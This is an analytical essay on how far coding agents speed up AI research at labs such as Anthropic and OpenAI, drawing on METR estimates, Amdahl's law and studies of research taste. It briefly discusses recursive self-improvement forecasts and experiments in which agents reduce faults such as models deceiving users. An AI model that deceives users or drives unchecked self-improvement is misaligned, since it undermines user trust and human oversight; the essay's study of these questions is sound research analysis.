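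In an example of transfer the other way, Lambert used Claude Code and Codex to make small tools for his job training models. He also built a web page for comparing a model's answers at different stages of training. But he found that even the best agents often struggled in complex codebases, so his experience in 2025 is evidence of overlap mainly for small, self-contained programs.

People disagree about whether customers or research came first in the labs' plans. The forum post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* claims that every serious competitor is trying to automate AI research, and that this is why coding agents were the only competent agents in 2025. On that view, other products are mostly a way to raise money. Lambert instead argues that Anthropic committed to code because of the size of the market it could grow into. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*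 (Field, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers, reports that better programming and better AI research were increasingly a top priority at the labs. Premise 2 can be true on either account, because a lab that trains an agent for its researchers can also sell it to customers.

### Four jobs compared

Suppose a bank wants to move its old payments program into a modern programming language. The job is large, but an agent can check its work by feeding the same payments to both versions and looking for differences. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a comparable job, the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line codebase, from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. A lab faces the same kind of work when it adapts its training code to a new make of chip. The skills of understanding unfamiliar code, keeping many files consistent and checking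 the new version against the old all carry over from the bank's job to the lab's, though knowledge of banking rules does not.

Building a website for a restaurant has much less in common with research. The agent needs to write working code, but the owner mostly cares how the site looks and whether diners can find the menu. Researchers need some design skill to make charts and pages for reading model output, but further gains in visual design would probably do little for research, even if customers paid well for them.

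Speeding up training kernels helps AI research, but few customers, such as banks, would ask for it. A kernel is a small program that tells a chip how to carry out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and training repeats that operation an enormous number of times. A computer can time a kernel and check its output against a slower version known to be correct, so the task is very well suited to reinforcement learning, and a lab can train a model to do it without any customer demand.

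In 2024, one of Owen's interviewees thought AI was far from being able to design this sort of code, because GPT-4's reasoning was too shallow to reconcile what researchers wanted with what the hardware needed. That doubt looks weaker now that, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems have found faster methods of matrix multiplication and improved the circuits of production chips.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on a closely related job. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic also sells these general models to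 software customers, so the same product upgrade sped up this research engineering task. However, the pilot covered only one task and can't show whether training on code caused the improvement.

How closely fixing a failed training run resembles commercial work depends on how the run failed. If a chip breaks or the program stops with an error message, the agent can read the logs, find the fault and restart the job, as it would for a customer whose website had gone down. A run that finishes normally but produces a worse model than expected is harder to diagnose. The cause could be a mistake in the code, a flaw in the data or a bad idea, and there is no failed test to show which. One of Owen's interviewees said that bugs that produce wrong results but no error were much harder to find, and that help with them would be "infinitely more useful". OpenAI's 79% success rate for monitoring runs doesn't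 establish that agents can make this diagnosis, since noticing that a run has gone wrong is easier than explaining why.

### Whether commercial and research code are too different

A broader objection is that commercial code and research code have different purposes. A bank usually knows what its program should do, but a researcher often writes a program to find out whether an idea works, so there may be no specification or known answer to test it against. One interviewee described asking an agent to try out a method from a paper. If the agent reports that the method failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Research also involves more novelty. Another interviewee pointed out that some training methods work only at very large scale, so the small examples an agent could learn from would be misleading.

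Customers and AI researchers both need agents that can handle large codebases, though many experiments need only a short script. Those scripts should be easier for an agent than a bank's decades-old system, and Lambert expected full automation to reach scripts and data analysis well before complex production code. But frontier labs also have huge production systems for training and serving models, where researchers, like the bank, need an agent that can keep working through old, tangled code.

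Similarly, Lee (2026) argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while tasks in real workplaces depend on other people and change as the work goes on. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is far messier than benchmarks, and that agents can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks.

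These are good reasons not to judge a research agent by its benchmark scores, but commercial work is messy too. In the bank's migration, nobody may remember why the old program rounds certain payments down, and the compliance department may change its requirements halfway through. Paying customers therefore give labs a reason to build agents that can handle vague and changing instructions, and researchers need such agents too. This argument holds for missing specifications and large codebases, but less well for novelty, because most customers want something that already exists elsewhere, adapted to their business.

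A researcher who uses an agent can supply some of what it lacks. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, success depended more on how well people knew their subject than on whether they were programmers. The study counted a session as successful only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, the success rate for each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the rate for software workers. Across all sessions, people new to the task succeeded 15% of the time, against 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge. Claude judged both the expertise and the outcomes, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that the agent's coding skill is useful to people who know their subject in many fields, including AI research.

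That supports the weak form of premise 2, that the two kinds of work overlap. The strong form, that they are fundamentally the same skill, is hard to reconcile with how unevenly models improve. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares models' scores in particular subjects with their general level. Most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering than their general scores would predict, and worse at mathematics, which AI research also uses. The gap in mathematics shrank to less than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so it may not last. But it persisted through several generations in which Claude was selling well to programmers, so a model can evidently improve in the skills its customers pay for while lagging in others that researchers need.

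## How much coding agents speed up a lab's research

An agent that can do part of a researcher's job supports premise 3 only if it makes AI models improve faster. Labs publish plenty of related figures, but these measure the share of code that AI writes, the volume of code, or the amount of work that agents finish, not the rate at which models improve.

Suppose an engineer who writes 100 lines of code a day sets up an agent that writes another 900. AI now writes 90% of the code, and the total is ten times what it was, though the engineer writes as much as before. If most of the agent's lines are unneeded tests, only a little more work gets done. And if that extra work is a neater internal dashboard, it may not improve the lab's next model.

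### The share and volume of AI-written code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code came out. Anthropic said in the amended filing for its share sale that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September, according to Business Standard.

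The 80% and 90% figures are from four months apart, but they may not count the same thing, so they may not show a rise. The 80% figure, from May, is a share of the lines in production code. For the 90% figure, Infobae points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a single change or a batch of changes. The filing also doesn't disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without human edits. By June, Anthropic's leaders were already claiming 90% or more on a looser count that included scripts and experimental code.

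The May figure was also conservative, because Anthropic could not trace the origin of every line, and the lines it did not credit to Claude included some that other software had generated automatically. The share becomes less informative as it nears 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% could mean that people write half as much code as before, or that they write the same amount and agents write about twice as much.

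The figures for code volume are larger. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, Anthropic reported that average daily volume per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If it used the same method for both figures, code output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. It is very unlikely that the amount of useful research grew that much.

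Anthropic itself said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. An agent may write 500 lines to do a job that an experienced engineer would have done in 50. But many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

### How much work agents take on and finish

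Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, first exceeded its monthly personnel costs in April 2026. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. The personnel costs exclude stock-based pay, which can be a large part of pay at technology companies, and the models probably cost less to run than their list prices.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure, among others: capital's share of spending on AI research, which would show a lab shifting its budget from people to machines. Anthropic's figure is a rough version of this, but it covers the whole company, including sales staff. It also measures spending rather than results, so $1,000 spent on an agent's failed attempts adds as much to the total as $1,000 spent on a breakthrough.

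In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI gave comparable figures for its research organisation alone. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. Until June, all the agents together ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure.

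eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the ratio of 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The ratio does not mean that agents were doing three-quarters of the research, because an agent that retries the same failing test all afternoon still adds half a workday to the total.

OpenAI therefore also looked at whether agents finished what researchers asked for. It used an AI classifier to judge sessions where it could establish the outcome, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so the figure doesn't show how much time the agents saved.

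In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that needs frequent intervention can still meet this definition. High-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote.

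Some of OpenAI's better evidence is that its researchers now ask colleagues for technical help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. Agents were probably solving at least some of these problems, since researchers would otherwise have had little reason to stop asking.

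Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, according to the company's R&D Automation Index, which is meant to cover all of that research. Mint reported that the share was less than 1% in February.

Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records to calculate the index. It acknowledged that labs have no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model might overestimate how much of a task another model completed, which would make 26% too high. But this would not easily explain such a large rise unless the overestimate grew over those six months.

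A 26% share of the work also isn't necessarily a 26% saving in time, because Claude might lead many small tasks that a person would have finished quickly, or a few that would have taken weeks. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, several times the company's number of employees, so supervising them presumably takes a lot of staff time.

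In a test on a single task, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about three times the original speed. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times the original speed.

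Anthropic warns against reading the 52-times figure as a real-world training speed-up. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from frontier training code. The test is better for comparing models with each other and with people, and by that measure models improved greatly in eleven months.

Anthropic also describes a case from its ordinary work. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. The case illustrates how an agent could save research time, but Anthropic chose it, so we can't tell from it how often such savings occur.

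### Staff estimates and a controlled trial

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about how the poll defined it.

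METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and noted that its own earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes part of that earlier research, a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for several years. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. When developers could use AI, most chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

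The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown is weak evidence about research at a lab in late 2026. The developers knew their own projects well, which left less for an assistant to add, and their tools were much weaker than current agents. An IBM engineer who commented on the trial already considered the next generation of Claude far better. In METR's later pilot on a fine-tuning script, a newer model also produced a large gain, though no group worked without AI.

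The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is more likely to remain relevant, because it concerns people rather than a particular model. They believed they were 20% faster when they were actually slower, but an error of that size would barely change the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff now report. Staff could still be wrong by more than that, since imagining months of work without AI is much harder than judging a single task.

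### Why faster coding gives a smaller research speed-up

Even if coding really were ten times as fast, research would not be. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, and coding takes up a fraction f of it. An agent makes the coding s times as fast and changes nothing else. The other work still takes 1 − f, and the coding now takes f/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

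speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If coding takes 40% of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its original time, a speed-up of 1.56 times. If coding becomes instantaneous, the project still takes 0.6 of its original time, so the speed-up can't exceed 1.67 times. The table shows the speed-up for different coding speeds and different shares of research time spent coding. The 60% column corresponds to the most optimistic of Owen's interviewees.

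| Coding becomes | Speed-up if coding is 40% of the time | Speed-up if coding is 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 8 times as fast | 1.54 | 2.11 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.56 | 2.17 |
| 45 times as fast | 1.64 | 2.42 |
| Instantaneous | 1.67 | 2.50 |

The first increases in coding speed bring most of the benefit. When coding takes up 40% of research time, making it 45 times as fast instead of eight times as fast raises the research speed-up only from 1.54 to 1.64. Even a large further increase in coding speed would therefore make little difference to research unless the rest of the work also got faster.

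Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applies the same reasoning in reverse, considering what Anthropic's eightfold increase in the volume of code implies about its researchers. He points out that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total code output only so far. When each project needs a fixed amount of code, the volume can grow only as fast as the number of finished projects. If coding took 40% of the time before the speedup, the volume could rise to at most 1.67 times its earlier level.

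Anthropic reported figures of eight times and then 45 times, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. Agents may also have sped up the other work, or each project may now involve far more code than it used to. The second seems likely to explain most of the increase, because code that takes almost no human effort doesn't have to be very useful to be worth writing. Kwa's modelling assumptions and conclusion are his own, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with them.

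### What Amdahl's law leaves out

The formula applies when an agent speeds up only one part of research, but OpenAI's researchers used agents more in every category of work between January and August 2026. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, running and analysing experiments takes 30% and becomes twice as fast, and the remaining 30% stays the same. The project then takes 0.04 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.49 of its original time, so it is slightly more than twice as fast. A modest gain outside coding can therefore shorten a project more than another huge gain in coding.

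Agents can also create new work. At Anthropic, Claude produced code faster than people could review it, so review became a bottleneck. If coding took 40% of a project's time and became ten times as fast, the whole project would go 1.56 times as fast. If extra review then added 10% of the original time, the project would take 74% as long as before, and the speed-up would fall to 1.35. Anthropic now has Claude check every change before it merges. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Claude's checks could therefore reduce the need for human review but not remove it.

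The formula also applies to a fixed list of tasks, whereas people change their plans when a task becomes quicker to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned someone to this for four years, so saying that Claude saved four years of work is misleading. Anthropic got a more reliable product while using little of an engineer's time.

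Coding agents can speed up research even if each experiment takes as long as before. A researcher who once had to decide which of five ideas deserved a week of programming could ask agents to build all five instead of guessing which will work. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI links this to greater use of its coding agent but notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may not explain the whole increase.

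Progress does not grow in proportion to the number of experiments. A good researcher tries the most promising idea first, so the other four are probably worth less. They also compete for the same chips, and an experiment that trains a model for three days still takes three days however quickly an agent wrote the code. Amdahl's law therefore underestimates the benefit of faster coding in some ways and overestimates it in others, and the only way to find the net effect is to measure how fast the models are improving.

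### The rate of progress at Anthropic

METR tried to do this at Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, its staff interviewed employees and examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In its November 5 report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

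The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Faster progress doesn't prove that AI caused it. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* warned that one apparent sign of acceleration might come from an unusually large increase in training compute. Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Several months later, with better data, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

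Another possible cause is that Anthropic had more people. Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and the rest to other causes, but it stressed that this split was very uncertain. It could not test the split by having Anthropic develop one model with AI and another without it.

If METR's figures are right, AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the earlier period, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72. The research speed-up compared with using no AI could be higher, because researchers were already using some AI before October 2025. If that AI had already made research 1.1 times as fast, the total speed-up would be about 1.9 times.

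Individual employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even if the answers were accurate, the need for reviews, computing power and other people's decisions would keep the company's speedup well below 12 times.

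METR gave reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. This fits Naam's argument that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But the estimate would soon be too low if further automation keeps speeding up the research.

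Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reported that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about one company.

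### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, also includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of this kind. The company's published estimates of the speed-up rose quickly during the second half of 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

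According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card (the technical report released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 times was higher mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. After reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

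McCandlish was more cautious. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy would follow within weeks.

These positions are closer than they look. Anthropic made its August statement before it had finished training at least one, and probably two, of the three recent internal models that METR examined, so it had less evidence of acceleration. In August, Anthropic also compared its research pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. METR's confidence interval extends well below two, so its result is compatible with a company that has not quite doubled its pace.

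Including internal models makes it much harder to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at public models could argue this. The size of the effect also surprised many specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Premise 3 doesn't depend on whether the true speedup is above or below two. Even at 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, Anthropic would make a year's progress in a little over nine months, though some of that gain could come from causes other than AI. The premise also doesn't require progress to keep accelerating by itself, which is a much stronger claim. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each one-point gain in AI capability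 has recently raised research productivity by about 9%, but self-sustaining acceleration would need 15%.

It is less certain how much of the speed-up comes from the coding ability customers pay for. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, which is also how most developers use Claude Code. But METR's estimate covers every use of AI in the company's research, and some of the fastest reported gains came from internal models that customers could not yet buy. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. If labs also recorded what kind of work led to each advance, the records would show how much of the acceleration came from better coding and how much from help with the rest of research.

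## What AI research needs besides coding

Even if coding agents account for much of Anthropic's speed-up, sceptics about premises 2 and 3 expect the gains from them to run out. Much of a researcher's job isn't programming, and if agents stay poor at the other work, that work will limit how fast research goes once writing code takes almost no time.

### The parts of the job that are not code

Suppose a lab's model loses track of long conversations, and a team of six has four months to improve it. The team first has to decide whether this is the right problem, since the same people and chips could be used to make the model better at mathematics. A bad choice doesn't produce an error message, and the lab may only find out a year later that customers don't care about the improvement.

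Then the team has to design an experiment. They learn little from comparing the old model with a changed one if the changed one was also trained on more data, because either difference could explain the result. And if no result would change what the team does next, the experiment wastes computing time, however good the code is.

The result may well be ambiguous. For example, the changed model might score two points higher on long conversations and one point lower on short ones, which could reflect a real improvement with a drawback, chance, or a bug. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

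After six weeks of weak results, someone has to decide whether to drop the idea, at the risk of abandoning a good one or losing months on a bad one. They also have to keep the project coherent through dozens of small changes, so that an experiment in the fourth month still answers the original question.

Finally, the team's members have to coordinate with each other and with people outside the team. Two members may want the same chips, the engineers who serve customers may object to a change that slows the model down, and the one person who remembers why a similar attempt failed may have moved to another project. The main public experiments test agents working alone or with other agents, so they provide little evidence about how well agents coordinate with people.

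### What research taste is

Most of these decisions, from choosing a problem to judging what a result means, depend on research taste. In principle, a lab could measure taste by giving two researchers equally good programmers, the same chips and the same amount of time. If one consistently made more progress, and luck didn't explain it, she would have better taste.

That comparison holds coding skill fixed, so taste must be something else. It also differs from general knowledge, because a researcher might know every published method for handling long conversations without knowing which would work on her lab's model. Taste is the ability to choose well among those methods before the results are in.

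If a lab had unlimited perfect programmers but no new ideas, the programmers would quickly build every experiment anyone had proposed, fix every bug and make the training code as fast as the chips allow. The lab's models would improve, perhaps by a lot. But the programmers would then have nothing left to build, and the lab would have no good way to decide which of its many experimental results would still hold in a model many times larger.

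The lab gets a large one-off gain and then slows down. No real lab is in this position, because they all employ people with ideas. The programmers could also generate variations mechanically and test them all, which would find some improvements without taste. How far that can go is one of the main disagreements about automated research.

### An automated coder and a superhuman researcher

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, distinguishes an automated coder, an AI system that fully automates coding, from a superhuman AI researcher, which would also have better research taste than people do. People often conflate these two milestones.

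An earlier forecast by the same group, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, defined a "superhuman coder" more exactly. A lab would have to be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the lab's best engineer. Those tasks include implementing experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first. Two of the forecasters expected the first such system to have at least the research taste of a median frontier researcher, but they left that out of the definition.

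In the newer model, AI automates coding first and research taste second, and an intelligence explosion can follow only after both. Between those two stages, coding takes almost no human effort, but people still make many of the research choices. How long this period lasts depends on how good AI's research taste is when the automated coder arrives and how quickly that taste improves.

The model measures an AI's taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher. In the model, someone three standard deviations above the median finds ideas that are about 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's, so an AI nine standard deviations above would find ideas 3.7³, or about 50, times as valuable. No human has ever been that far above the median, so nobody knows whether this is right. The developers reply that limits built into the model slow the growth in value at that level. Their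 estimate for the ordinary human range relies partly on a survey with only 12 responses.

The dates are also uncertain. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one parameter could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether the length of tasks that agents can handle grows faster than exponentially. METR's own simpler model treats coding and taste as one skill, so it can't be used to estimate the gap between them.

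The distinction between coding and choosing experiments is more useful here than the dates. A bank that pays to have its payments program rewritten gives a lab a strong reason to build an automated coder, but much less reason to build an agent with good judgement about which experiments to run. Premise 2 is therefore weaker for that skill.

### Agents alone with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents real research questions and asked people who had already spent months on those questions to grade the results. They took the questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or looked them up.

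One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving data unlike its training data, as a bank's loan model might in a recession. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra credit for chips and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty chip environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

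The agents' first ideas were good, and both reviewers noticed similarities to their own early approaches. The agents ran into trouble when early tests went badly. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the question about tables, the agent ruled out six approaches in 14 hours, mainly by testing them on artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no useful signal existed inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

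Both agents could also send drafts to automated reviewers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Twelve of the study's collaborators made predictions before seeing any results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which was far too pessimistic.

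Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, in case the agent software was to blame. This agent found a better dataset, in which the change was real. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left little for scaling up a candidate. It also made no new contribution.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. Anthropic has released stronger models since the study. Still, models from two companies failed in the same ways.

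The agents worked alone, which matters for premise 3. In a lab, a researcher might have looked at the table experiments on the first evening and asked for real data. The rejections are good evidence that a lab could not hand whole projects to the models of mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that those models didn't help researchers.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested research judgement on a smaller scale, using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers took a detour while investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It gave each model the work up to that moment and asked it to propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

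Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so a lot of sensible alternatives would have won. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

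These figures give a rough idea of when a lab should let the model decide. Let p be the share of moments at which the researcher is about to go wrong. If the model always decided, it would make the better choice 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) of the time. That exceeds 50% only when p is above 0.68, and Anthropic's researchers presumably go wrong much less often than that.

A researcher can ignore a model's suggestions, though, so the model can be useful long before it should be in charge. The rise from 51% to 64% also suggests that this kind of judgement is improving quickly. The test covers judgement about the next hour of an investigation, which is fairly close to the debugging that customers pay for. It doesn't cover deciding what a team should study next year.

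### Agents on problems with a score

Agents have done far better on research problems that come with a reliable score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

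The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has closed 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, for a score of 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they were free to invent methods and had many more hours. But they came up with their own ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to try next, which is a good part of what people mean by research.

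The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up worked on mathematics but worsened results on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which could easily have been noise. They tried only one method and suspect they adapted it poorly.

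In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a larger experiment on ten common faults in language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with a user's false belief. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour on one chip and get a score. Methods that made the model noticeably worse at other things didn't count.

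For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. For all ten faults, the agents' top methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

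In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model trained on this data scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Agents can therefore do useful work on a commercial model as well as small test models, although this trial measured only the ten faults.

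These experiments suggest that whether a problem has a quick, trustworthy score matters more than whether it is coding or research. An agent that improves a training method by trying, measuring and trying again works much as it does when it repairs a customer's program until the tests pass. The skill that customers pay for plausibly carries over to that kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly on problems that had no quick, trustworthy score.

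### Training taste from results

Models may be able to learn research taste like any other skill. A lab could record every proposed experiment and its result, then train a model to predict the results from the proposals. Wen and colleagues point out that automated research would supply unusually good data for this, because agents log the failures that published papers leave out. Chan and colleagues note that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

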